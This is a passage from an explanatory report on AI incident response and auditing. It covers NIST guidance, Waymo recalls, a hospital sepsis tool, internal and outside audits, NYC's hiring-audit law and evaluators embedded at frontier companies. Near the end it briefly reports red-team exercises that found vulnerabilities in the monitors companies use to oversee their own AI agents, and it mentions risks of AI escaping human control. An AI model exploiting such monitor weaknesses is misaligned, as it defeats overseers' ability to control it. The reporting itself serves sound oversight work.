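NIST publishes detailed guidance on responding to cyberattacks, which it last revised in April 2025. The guidance fits the case of the hidden text in the referral letter, which was an attack, but it fits the maternity ward case much less well, because the tool there failed while working normally.

NIST held a workshop on this problem on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. Raunak and Cihon, both from NIST, proposed one set of guidance for attacks on AI systems and another for harm from misuse or malfunction. These categories sometimes overlap. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, pointed out that misuse becomes a security incident when a company's hosted model answers a request it should have refused.

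NIST published the findings in November as Internal Report 8621, which identifies areas for future work: updating the cybersecurity guidance, helping model developers prepare for incidents, improving monitoring and the collection of evidence, sharing information about incidents, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. Clarifying responsibilities matters most to the hospital, which needs to know before an emergency whether it or the vendor should switch off a faulty feature.

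Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation by an industry group at the workshop, distinguishes two kinds of information sharing: the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments, and formal notice to a public authority. A company could exchange safety knowledge often without ever reporting a failure to anyone who could penalise it.

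The findings are participants' opinions, and the workshop tested no procedures. But the findings show that in late 2026, years after hospitals and other organisations began relying on AI, the US standards agency was still working out what guidance to write on AI failures.

### Waymo's freeway incidents

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had to correct the same kind of fault twice in 2026. Its driverless cars sometimes drove into freeway construction zones. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in the Phoenix area they passed ramp-closure signs and entered construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones of closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area.

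Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the Phoenix events on 20 April, according to the filing quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026). CBT News reports that the committee restricted freeway driving after the incidents, and that the company's safety board voted on 8 June to issue a recall. For a robotaxi, a recall usually means a software update and a formal report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator.

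NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's explanation that the cars could fail to recognise a construction zone or give too much priority to avoiding other hazards. These faults need different tests, because a car that recognises a construction zone might still swerve in among the workers to avoid a lorry. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June, according to the recall entry *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*.

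The problem came back, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Another Waymo car tried to pass police who were holding back freeway traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes a DMV spokesperson calling the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

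In the spring, Waymo seems to have acted largely on its own initiative. The published accounts mention no order requiring the April review or the June vote, though federal law requires a company that finds a safety defect to report and remedy it. It is less clear whether the May restriction was voluntary, because the DMV later referred to "prior restrictions and corrective actions" without saying who had imposed them.

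In the autumn, Waymo stopped carrying passengers on California's freeways only after the DMV ordered it to. It then halted freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority, by its own decision but under pressure. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company filed two more recalls on 19 November. One covers closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other followed a collision and covers intersections where police direct traffic by hand. Waymo had already finished the update for that problem on 6 November.

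A preset limit might have taken the cars off the freeways sooner. If Waymo had promised in June to stop freeway driving after three more entries into closed lanes, it would have had to stop by 6 November, and probably in October.

According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the DMV now wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV would need to define "reliably" with a number, such as 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one closed lane in every 1,000 it meets. A car with that failure rate would pass n independent tests with probability 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3,000. Waymo would therefore have to handle about 3,000 varied closures without a mistake. It could run many of them in simulation, if the simulated closures were realistic enough.

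A company's statement that it has fixed a fault is not enough to show that the fix works. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus could start moving again while the bus's red lights were still flashing. NHTSA is now investigating whether the fix failed, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed it.

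Waymo's best defence is its crash record. According to Potter, the company claims 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers across its driverless miles. If the figure is right, taking the cars off city streets as well could have led to more injuries, so it made sense for the DMV to restrict only freeway driving. But the figure combines all driverless miles, so it cannot show that the cars are safe on freeways. Crash counts also omit cases where a car drives through a construction zone and misses the workers only by luck.

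### Withdrawal and what it leaves behind

Some systems are not worth repairing, but switching one off can also cause harm. NIST suggests in its Playbook that organisations ask users and affected groups how decommissioning a system might hurt them. Nurses who have relied on the sepsis tool for three years may be out of practice at scoring vital signs by hand, so the hospital should retrain them before switching it off. It also needs to find every other program that uses the tool's score. Software that assigns intensive-care beds might otherwise keep using a patient's last stored score long after her condition has changed.

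The vendor has little reason to answer questions once its contract ends. The hospital should agree with the vendor in advance on how long the vendor will keep the final model and its logs, and whether the vendor may continue using the hospital's data.

Upol Ehsan and colleagues argue in *The Algorithmic Imprint* (2022) that even an orderly withdrawal does not undo what a system has done. They studied the algorithm used to standardise grades for A-levels, the British school-leaving exams that students take in many countries, after the pandemic forced exam boards to cancel the 2020 exams. The authorities dropped the algorithm after protests. Through 47 interviews over more than a year about what happened in Bangladesh, Ehsan and colleagues found that it had lasting effects on institutions, relationships and individual students. For example, the replacement grades relied on predictions that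 schools had submitted for the algorithmic grading process.

A study of one country cannot fully separate the algorithm's effects from those of the pandemic and the cancelled exams. The argument is still convincing, and it applies to the hospital. After the hospital withdraws the sepsis tool, its scores will remain in patients' records, and another vendor may train a new model on them. Some women will be living with the effects of late treatment, and the hospital should finish tracing those women even though it no longer has a tool to fix.

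## Internal audits across the lifecycle

The hospital learned about the problem in the maternity ward from a midwife, but the vendor already had most of the facts. It had trained the tool on very few pregnant patients, and the tool had performed poorly for women under 40 in the vendor's own tests. An internal audit, which an organisation's own staff carry out, could have brought those facts to someone senior before release.

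In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues set out a detailed procedure for internal audits across an AI system's lifecycle. All but one of them worked at Google. Their auditors judge a product against the company's own published AI principles, because no general standard existed. Critics had called such principles vague, but an audit at least forces a company to decide what it meant by "safety".

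### From scoping to the final report

The procedure has five stages, followed by work on the findings.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Possible signatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Product requirements, the company's AI principles | Ethical review of the intended use, social impact assessment | An executive outside the product team |
| Mapping | Records of earlier versions, interviews with staff | Maps of the system and of who worked on it, first list of possible failures | The head of each team on the map |
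| Artifact collection | Model cards, datasheets describing the data, design documents | Checklist of what exists and what is missing | Lead auditor |
| Testing | The system, the ranked list of failures | Test results, chart of risks | Lead auditor |
| Reflection | Test results, the principles from scoping | Final risk analysis, plan to reduce the risks | Lead auditor and head of engineering |
| After the findings | All the earlier documents | Remediation plan, design history file, summary report | Chief executive |

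Raji and colleagues treat the last row as part of the reflection stage. They divide the writing between the auditors and the product team but don't say who should sign, so the signatories in the last column are only suggestions for the sepsis vendor. In a later inquiry, signatures would help the hospital's board see who had accepted a known risk.

Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with a fictional consultancy that has two clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, and the other wants a tool that screens for child abuse.

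During scoping, the auditors spend little time on the software itself. They ask whom it will affect and look at similar products. A bad child-welfare screening tool can contribute to a child's death or break up a family, a far greater harm than the annoyance a bad photo booth causes. The auditors also consult independent experts and marginalised groups, since developers may not notice their own assumptions.

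Mapping relies heavily on interviews, because one engineer's choice of data and another's choice of model can each be sensible and still combine badly. The auditors also start listing possible failures. For example, the booth may not respond to autistic customers or to people whose culture expects a solemn face in photographs, and false alarms from the screening tool may overwhelm staff.

The auditors then collect the documents and can sometimes make the product team write missing ones. They learn that about 78% of the people in the booth's training photographs are 45 or younger. Next, they test each system with inputs chosen to make it fail, and find that the booth works less well for under-represented groups. For the screening tool, they vary the profiles to see whether the model has learned to associate race or poverty with abuse.

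At the reflection stage, the consultancy could retrain the booth's model on more varied faces and leave the automatic trigger off until a customer turns it on. It might cancel the screening tool. The power to cancel is the most valuable part of the procedure, but both clients are imaginary, so we don't know whether a real company would give up the contract. Raji and colleagues also don't specify how similar the results for different groups must be before a product is acceptable.

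### Failure modes and effects analysis

The list of failures comes from failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a method engineers use for aircraft and medical devices. Before anything breaks, they write down each way a design could fail, with its cause and effect, and decide which failures to address first.

Raji and colleagues do not prescribe a scoring scale for the FMEA. Engineers commonly give each failure three scores from 1 to 10, for how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, and multiply them. A row for the sepsis tool might look like this:

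| Failure | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alert for a maternity patient with sepsis | Few pregnant patients in the training data | Late treatment, possible death | 9 | 6 | 8 | 432 |

The row shows the vendor three ways to lower the risk, but the product of its three scores can mislead. If the hospital starts comparing its wards every month, the detection score drops from 8 to 3 and the product falls to 162, although the tool still misses just as many women. A rare but deadly failure scored 9, 2 and 6 also has the same product, 108, as a slow-loading screen scored 3, 6 and 6. The vendor should therefore deal with every failure that could kill someone, whatever its product.

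Raji and colleagues use a simpler chart that ranks each risk as high, mid or low based on its likelihood and severity, so better detection would not improve a risk's ranking. However, they estimate likelihood from how often a failure occurs in adversarial testing. Those tests use inputs chosen to cause trouble, so they are good for finding failures but provide little evidence of how often nurses would encounter them.

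### What the procedure leaves for after launch

Raji and colleagues place the audit during development and before launch. They want to catch problems early, because outside audits usually begin after a system has harmed people.

"Closing the AI Accountability Gap" says much less about systems in use than about systems in development. It calls adversarial testing of launched products a possible best practice and says the failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) should include the results. The design history file also lets an investigator reconstruct earlier decisions. But the paper doesn't say when a second audit should take place or what event, such as a software update, should trigger one. This is surprising because it praises medical device makers for monitoring their products after sale and updating the risk file as new hazards appear.

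The vendor could easily fill this gap by repeating the mapping and testing stages after every major update or serious incident, and the hospital could do the same before using the tool on a new kind of ward.

### Continuous auditing

Even an audit after every update gives only a snapshot. Since the 1980s, accountants have discussed continuous auditing, in which software checks records as staff create them. *Auditing of AI* (2024), a review of the field, describes a version for AI in which a support system for auditors automatically checks, almost in real time, whether an AI system meets the relevant norms and standards.

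This overlaps with monitoring, but a continuous audit can also check whether staff followed their own rules. For the sepsis tool, the work might divide like this:

| Software can check | A person must judge |
|---|---|
| Whether every ward runs the approved version | Whether the hospital should have approved it |
| Whether each change of threshold has a recorded approval | Whether the reason for the change was good |
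| Whether every score above the threshold produced an alert | Whether nurses can cope with that many alerts |
| Whether somebody answered each alarm in time | Whether the response dealt with the fault |
| Whether each ward's results are within the limits | Whether the limits make sense |

The head of the data team recorded her approval when she raised the alert threshold to 0.7. The software would have accepted the change, but only a person could have asked whether the higher threshold put patients at risk.

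Automatic checks can also produce too many warnings. At 3.5 million scores a year, a check that wrongly flags one in 10,000 would produce 350 false warnings, or about one a day. The checking software can fail too, so the auditors could test it by planting a few known errors each month and counting how many it catches.

*AuditMAI* (2024) found that continuous AI auditing lacked clear standards and technical tools, and that most published processes still relied on people to collect evidence. Continuous auditing currently suits internal auditors best because it needs constant access to the live system.

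### The GAO's questions for auditors

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is a framework of 31 practices under four principles: governance, data, performance and monitoring. Agencies can use it to assess themselves, and their auditors can use it too. For each practice, GAO lists questions to ask, documents to collect and people to interview. The table paraphrases one question for each of the five monitoring practices.

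| Practice | Question | Evidence at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | How often does the organisation monitor the system, and is that often enough? | The schedule, and results showing that staff kept to it |
| Drift | Did it base the acceptable range of drift on a risk assessment? | Minutes explaining the limits |
| Traceability | Did it record the results and its response? | The March figures for the maternity ward and the letter to the vendor |
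| Ongoing assessment | Does it still need the system, and how will it know when to retire it? | A comparison with nurses scoring vital signs by hand |
| Scaling | Under what conditions can it extend the system to new uses? | Tests from before the tool reached the maternity ward |

The hospital would have failed on the last row, which might have been enough to prevent the harm.

GAO covers the period after launch much better than Raji and colleagues do. The NIST framework lets an organisation choose its own risk tolerance, but GAO also tells the auditor to assess whether the chosen limits suit the risk. An auditor could therefore object if the hospital set only a hospital-wide limit on missed cases. GAO developed the practices from published work and expert advice, and has not shown that following them reduces harm.

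### What GAO found in federal agencies

GAO is independent of the agencies it reviews, so its audits are external, but its findings show what an agency's internal auditors could have discovered by asking the same questions.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) assessed a tool at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, against 11 of the practices. The tool looks for personal information in reports about cyber threats so that staff can remove what is unnecessary before CISA shares the reports. CISA had fully implemented four practices and partly implemented five. It had not implemented the two on data.

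CISA could not document where the tool's development data came from. The people involved had left, and the agency kept records for only three years. It had a monitoring plan for the larger information-sharing service but not for the AI component, because officials did not write plans for smaller components. It measured how accurately the tool flagged personal information, but not whether the tool made sharing faster, which was one of the tool's purposes.

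An internal auditor could have found all this without seeing inside the model. But GAO assessed whether CISA had evidence of good practice, so the results do not show how often the tool let personal information through. The department agreed to all eight recommendations.

Some agencies do not have a reliable list of systems to audit. The department's public inventory included a second cybersecurity system that officials later told GAO was not AI. MeriTalk's *SBA falls short on mandated AI disclosure, GAO warns* reports that the Small Business Administration published none of the required inventories from 2021 to 2024. The task is also growing, as federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026).

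Risk scoring is another weakness. When GAO reviewed agencies' assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure, it found that none had fully matched its protective measures to the risks, because none had evaluated how large the risks were. Even a rough FMEA would have required them to estimate this. The agencies had only 90 days for their first assessments, which is a fair excuse for the poor quality.

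The most recent review covers the Department of Defense, which reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in October, recommends that the department's chief AI office clarify who does what in the group that discusses responsible AI, and address its staffing needs. Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office overseeing responsible use had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February.

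GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs. Ten selected projects cannot represent all 378, but this uncertainty about monitoring military AI is worrying.

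### Whether an employer can bury its own audit

An organisation can limit the scope of an internal audit, ignore the findings or hide them. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) objects that internal audits are not independent and that enforcing them depends on the organisation's goodwill.

Raji and colleagues reply that outside auditors often have only black-box access, while insiders can examine training data and unfinished versions, and can stop a product before it hurts anyone. For example, an employee of the sepsis vendor could have counted the pregnant patients in the training data in an afternoon, months before any hospital bought the tool.

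But the reply shows only that insiders are more likely to find a fault, while the objection is about what happens next. If a manager limits the audit to general medical wards, the auditors may honestly report that the tool works well. If they find the maternity problem, they present it to the company's leaders and the product team, who may want to launch anyway. The procedure doesn't require the company to delay the launch or show its customers the report. Contracts or laws can also give outsiders better access, so the insiders' advantage may not last.

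Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and warn that audits can become a way of managing a company's reputation. Their main safeguard is a fixed, published procedure. They cite surveys on tax audits suggesting that companies take the results more seriously when auditors follow a fixed and vetted method. A fixed procedure makes it harder to narrow an audit, because a skipped stage leaves a gap in the file, but it does little to stop managers from ignoring or suppressing the findings.

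They also point out that internal audits have helped control risk in finance, aviation and pharmaceuticals. But internal audits in those industries are part of a wider system of required checks, so the comparison supports internal audits backed by a regulator and is weak evidence for internal audits alone.

Other industries usually address this by having auditors report to the board instead of to the managers they audit. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) consider how this could work at companies that build the most capable models. They favour an internal head of audit who can bring in outside specialists, which keeps the most sensitive information inside the company and adds some independence. They acknowledge that independence may be hard to preserve at a fast-moving company run by its founder, where the board may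 be reluctant to overrule him.

The auditors would examine the models, the systems around them (such as access controls and incident response) and the company's decision-making. Findings about models go out of date fastest. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit would miss two or three releases. Rules about who can stop a launch change more slowly, so an annual check may be enough for them.

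Evidence about current practice is limited. Gomez and colleagues report that AI developers pay outsiders to test particular models and certify their security, but they found little evidence that anyone checks whether the companies as a whole follow their own safety frameworks. Their paper compares designs but does not test any. *Auditing of AI* likewise found little empirical research on whether audit procedures are feasible or effective.

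*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) examines what happens to findings after an audit. Four people who evaluate AI in online retail were given audit records and asked what they would need to know before acting on them. Four people in one industry cannot show how companies generally behave, but the question is a good one. An audit record is much harder to ignore if it gives the miss rate, the version, the affected wards and the name of the person who must respond than if it only states that "the tool performs poorly for some women."

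The sepsis vendor could make its audit findings harder to suppress by adopting two rules. The head of audit would send each audit summary to the board and customers on the same day managers receive it, and only the board could dismiss her. The board could still ignore the findings, but the hospital would know about them and could refuse to use the tool on its maternity ward.

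## Outside audits: independence, evidence and effects

Even if the vendor's head of audit sends every summary to customers, the hospital has to trust that she checked the right things. An outside auditor has less reason to protect the vendor but may see much less of the system. Her independence and access depend a lot on who invited her, if anyone did.

A developer or deployer can hire a contractor, known as a second-party auditor, to audit a system. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) puts the big accounting firms and specialist audit companies in this group. A third-party auditor, such as a public inspectorate, works for neither the developer nor the deployer. Journalists, academics and users often audit a system without anyone's permission, by testing a public product or collecting its outputs.

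| Auditor | Who chooses the scope | Who pays | Who may publish | Example for the sepsis tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired contractor | The client | The client | Usually the client | A consultancy tests the tool for the vendor |
| Independent third party | The auditor or a law, within the access available | Taxpayers, donors or a levy on the industry | The auditor, sometimes after the company removes secrets | Inspectors test the tool at five hospitals |
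| Outsider without permission | The outsider | A newspaper, a university or nobody | The outsider, at her own legal risk | A journalist collects records from families |

Labels for auditors vary. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, call anyone under contract to the audited company an internal auditor, even a consultant from another company. This definition could help buyers, because a vendor may advertise an "independent" report that it commissioned, paid for and could have kept secret.

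Epic's sepsis model is hard to audit without permission because a journalist can't log in to it. The Michigan researchers could test it only because their own hospital used it and had the patients' records. Face analysis services were much easier to test because anyone could buy access online.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru tested how accurately services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) classified faces as male or female. Existing test collections contained mostly lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru made their own from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They labelled each face by gender and skin type, then compared the services' error rates for each combination.

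For lighter-skinned men, no service was wrong more than 0.8% of the time. For darker-skinned women, the error rates ranged from 20.8% to 34.7%.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the services again in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, first test | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
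|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

Chance cannot explain these improvements. The collection included 271 darker-skinned women, and even IBM, which improved least, went from about 94 mistakes to 46.

It is harder to show that the audit caused the improvements. The results for Amazon and Kairos show that the whole industry had not fixed the problem by August 2018, but the two companies are a weak comparison group because the first test did not include them. If Amazon's error rate had fallen from 50% to 31%, it would have improved about as much as Microsoft without any audit. Buolamwini and Gebru also did not randomly select the three companies they audited, some of which may have been planning an update anyway. The second test reused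 the first test's photographs, so a company could have tuned its service to official portraits without improving it much for ordinary snapshots.

Publicity still seems the most likely cause of much of the change, because all three companies improved most for the group that the audit had highlighted, and did so within months of publication. *Saving Face* (2020) also supports this explanation. It tested several companies on a different set of faces and found smaller gaps between groups at those that auditors had already named. These included Amazon, which had released an updated service after the second audit.

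*Saving Face* also found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps in guessing gender, the task on which auditors had publicly tested them. Companies may fix only what an audit measures. If a newspaper exposed the sepsis tool's failures on maternity wards, the vendor might correct those and never check the tool's results for patients on dialysis.

A more accurate product may not satisfy critics, because some objected to police use of face recognition however well it worked. In June 2020 IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its service for a year. The audits had given campaigners good evidence, but the companies acted during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and nobody can separate the audits' influence from that of the protests.

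Users can start an audit too. In 2020, Twitter users posted pictures suggesting that the site's software for cropping photo previews favoured white faces. As *Can AI be Auditable?* recounts, independent researchers and Twitter's own staff confirmed the bias, and the company stopped using the software for most previews. Twitter could easily do this because it could show the whole picture instead.

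### Which audits have consequences

These cases are famous because changes followed them. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and reviewed examples of work by journalists, campaign groups, governments, law firms and consultancies. They found that only some audits led to a change in a product, policy or company's conduct.

The effects of academic audits were often unclear. Many academics aimed to publish and made no specific demand of the company. Only 14% of the abstracts about particular products, models or algorithms used the word "accountability". The audits that led to the most visible changes tended to name a company publicly and attract attention from reporters, campaigners or regulators.

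Journalists' investigations have led to lawsuits, regulatory action and changes to products. After the Financial Times investigated a Microsoft collection of celebrity faces, the company withdrew it. Foxglove, a British non-profit law firm, helped end the Home Office's use of an algorithm that sorted visa applications. Government auditors can impose penalties directly. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) gives the example of the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which fined TikTok over its use of children's data.

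Birhane and colleagues could rarely tell what commercial audits had achieved. One law firm markets its work as "privileged and confidential", and consultancies seldom publish their reports. Some of these audits may have prevented harm, since a client can quietly fix a fault before release. But outsiders cannot tell whether the client fixed the fault or ignored the report. This secrecy makes it easy to use an audit to appear accountable without being so, which critics call audit-washing.

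Their review can't be used to estimate a success rate for any kind of auditor. The researchers chose prominent examples from outside academia, where an audit that changed nothing is less likely to become prominent, and they counted media coverage as an effect. The pattern is still plausible because, in Bovens's terms, a finding has more effect when it reaches a forum that can impose consequences.

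Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed auditors for *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022). They identified 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved or was relevant to algorithmic audits, received 152 survey responses and interviewed ten leaders in the field. They recommended that laws require independent audits against clear standards, that companies disclose the main findings, and that auditors involve the people a system might harm. They also recommended telling people when an algorithm helps make a decision about them. The survey is good evidence of what auditors find difficult, but weaker evidence that mandatory audits would work, because auditors would gain business from such a law.

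Software for auditors also has gaps. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and examined 390 tools. Many tools helped people set standards or measure a model's performance, but far fewer helped them discover who was being harmed or turn a finding into pressure for change. An auditor of the sepsis tool could choose among many programs for comparing error rates, but would have much less help finding the women whose sepsis it had missed.

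Raji co-wrote nearly all this research, including the follow-up to *Gender Shades* and the reviews of the field. This doesn't make the work wrong, and she has often criticised weak audits. But much of the evidence that audits matter comes from a small group of people who conduct audits and campaign for them, so studies by others would be valuable.

### New York's mandatory audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is a test case for mandatory audits. Since July 2023, employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. Employers who break the law face civil penalties.

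The main measure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group with the highest rate. Suppose a tool recommends 120 of 400 men and 84 of 400 women for an interview. The rates are 30% and 21%, so the impact ratio for women is 21 ÷ 30 = 0.70. By a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 can be a sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so the employer can keep using the tool unless another law forbids it.

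The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, including combinations of them, but not age or disability. It does not test whether the tool picks people who can do the job, so a tool that chose candidates at random could get an excellent impact ratio.

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, tested whether employers were publishing their audits. A team of 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports for 18 and notices to candidates for 13.

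The other 373 had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules define this narrowly: a tool's output must be the only factor in a decision, count for more than any other factor, or override a conclusion that people reached in another way. Employers decide whether their own tools qualify. If a company's website has no audit, the company might not use AI at all, might treat a tool's output as one factor among several, or might be ignoring the law, and a job applicant cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

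Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. They probably give too favourable a picture of the tools in use, because an employer that received a bad result would have had a strong incentive to decide that the law did not cover its tool and leave the audit unpublished. The tools may still have been as even-handed as reported.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, did not resolve this uncertainty. The New York State Comptroller examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and its compliance reviews. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department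 had found one possible breach, and that state auditors who looked at 32 companies found 17 more that it had missed.

According to a newsletter from the Comptroller, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department struggled to spot breaches by employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Applicants often did not know that a tool had screened them, so they could hardly complain, and the city had in effect relied on employers to report themselves.

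The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. More inspections would help, but the gap in the law would remain. The city could require every large employer to file a short annual statement listing its hiring software and explaining why any tool falls outside the law. It could also require vendors to name their customers confidentially, so that an inspector could compare the two lists. An employer would then have to file a false statement to hide a tool, which is riskier than saying nothing.

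### Protection for outsiders who test without permission

A student who reads an employer's website takes little legal risk, but someone who tests the hiring tool itself may have to invent applicants, which could break the terms of service.

The researchers in *Sandvig v. Barr* wanted to create false profiles on job sites to test for discrimination, and feared prosecution under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that breaking a site's terms of service in this way would not violate the Act. Companies could still close researchers' accounts or sue them for breach of contract. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertisements that volunteers had seen and agreed to share, which cut off a main source of their data. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy.

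In 2024, Longpre and other researchers proposed that generative AI companies promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow rules on disclosing flaws. They called this a legal safe harbour. Companies would also promise not to suspend these testers' accounts, since a ban can end a project just as a lawsuit can. Testers risk being banned because they often have to ask a model for harmful content to see whether it refuses, and the company's software can't distinguish them from people who want the content.

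Companies reasonably worry that criminals would pose as researchers. An independent panel could approve projects in advance and hear appeals against bans, so that the company would neither have to trust every claim nor decide alone who deserved protection. The promises of protection would also need legal force, because a company can change a voluntary policy just when a researcher finds something embarrassing.

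### Evaluators inside frontier companies

Outsiders can test a public chatbot but cannot see models that a developer uses only internally. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the companies building the most capable models give embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

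Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator, had begun to receive such access. The company had also signed a White House accord in which AI developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees received workspace and company equipment, and that Anthropic kept the power to require redactions of some sensitive findings.

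Auditors with inside access can find faults that nobody outside could. METR lists two three-week exercises from 2026 in which its staff attacked the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. The first, at Anthropic, revealed several new vulnerabilities. The second, at OpenAI, involved another organisation, Redwood Research. OpenAI said it had since fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its live system, but METR had not verified this.

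Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, thinks it is too soon to talk about audits. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. An accountant can check a balance sheet against agreed rules, but an evaluator who judges a model "low risk" is giving an expert opinion, which other experts can test only if they see the evidence. This is a strong reason not to treat evaluators' reports as certificates, but also a reason to start producing them now and publish as much as possible, since standards usually develop from practice.

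### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speedup came from AI. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may have less and less time to test each model.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked from 12 August to 29 October. They held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised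 by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Readers can examine part of the case. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. These figures alone would support only a cautious conclusion.

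METR also relied on evidence that readers cannot see. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic improvements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it did so. It acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

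Anthropic's reason deserves some weight, because publishing how to make faster progress could worsen a race between companies. But any company would make the same argument to protect its lead, and outsiders cannot judge whether each redaction was necessary. In an earlier review of a different Anthropic report, METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance, but in November it recorded the company's reason without endorsing it.

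Anthropic also influenced the scope. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. It was important that METR disclosed this, because someone reading only the final estimate would not know that a question of public interest had been removed.

### The dispute over the August risk report

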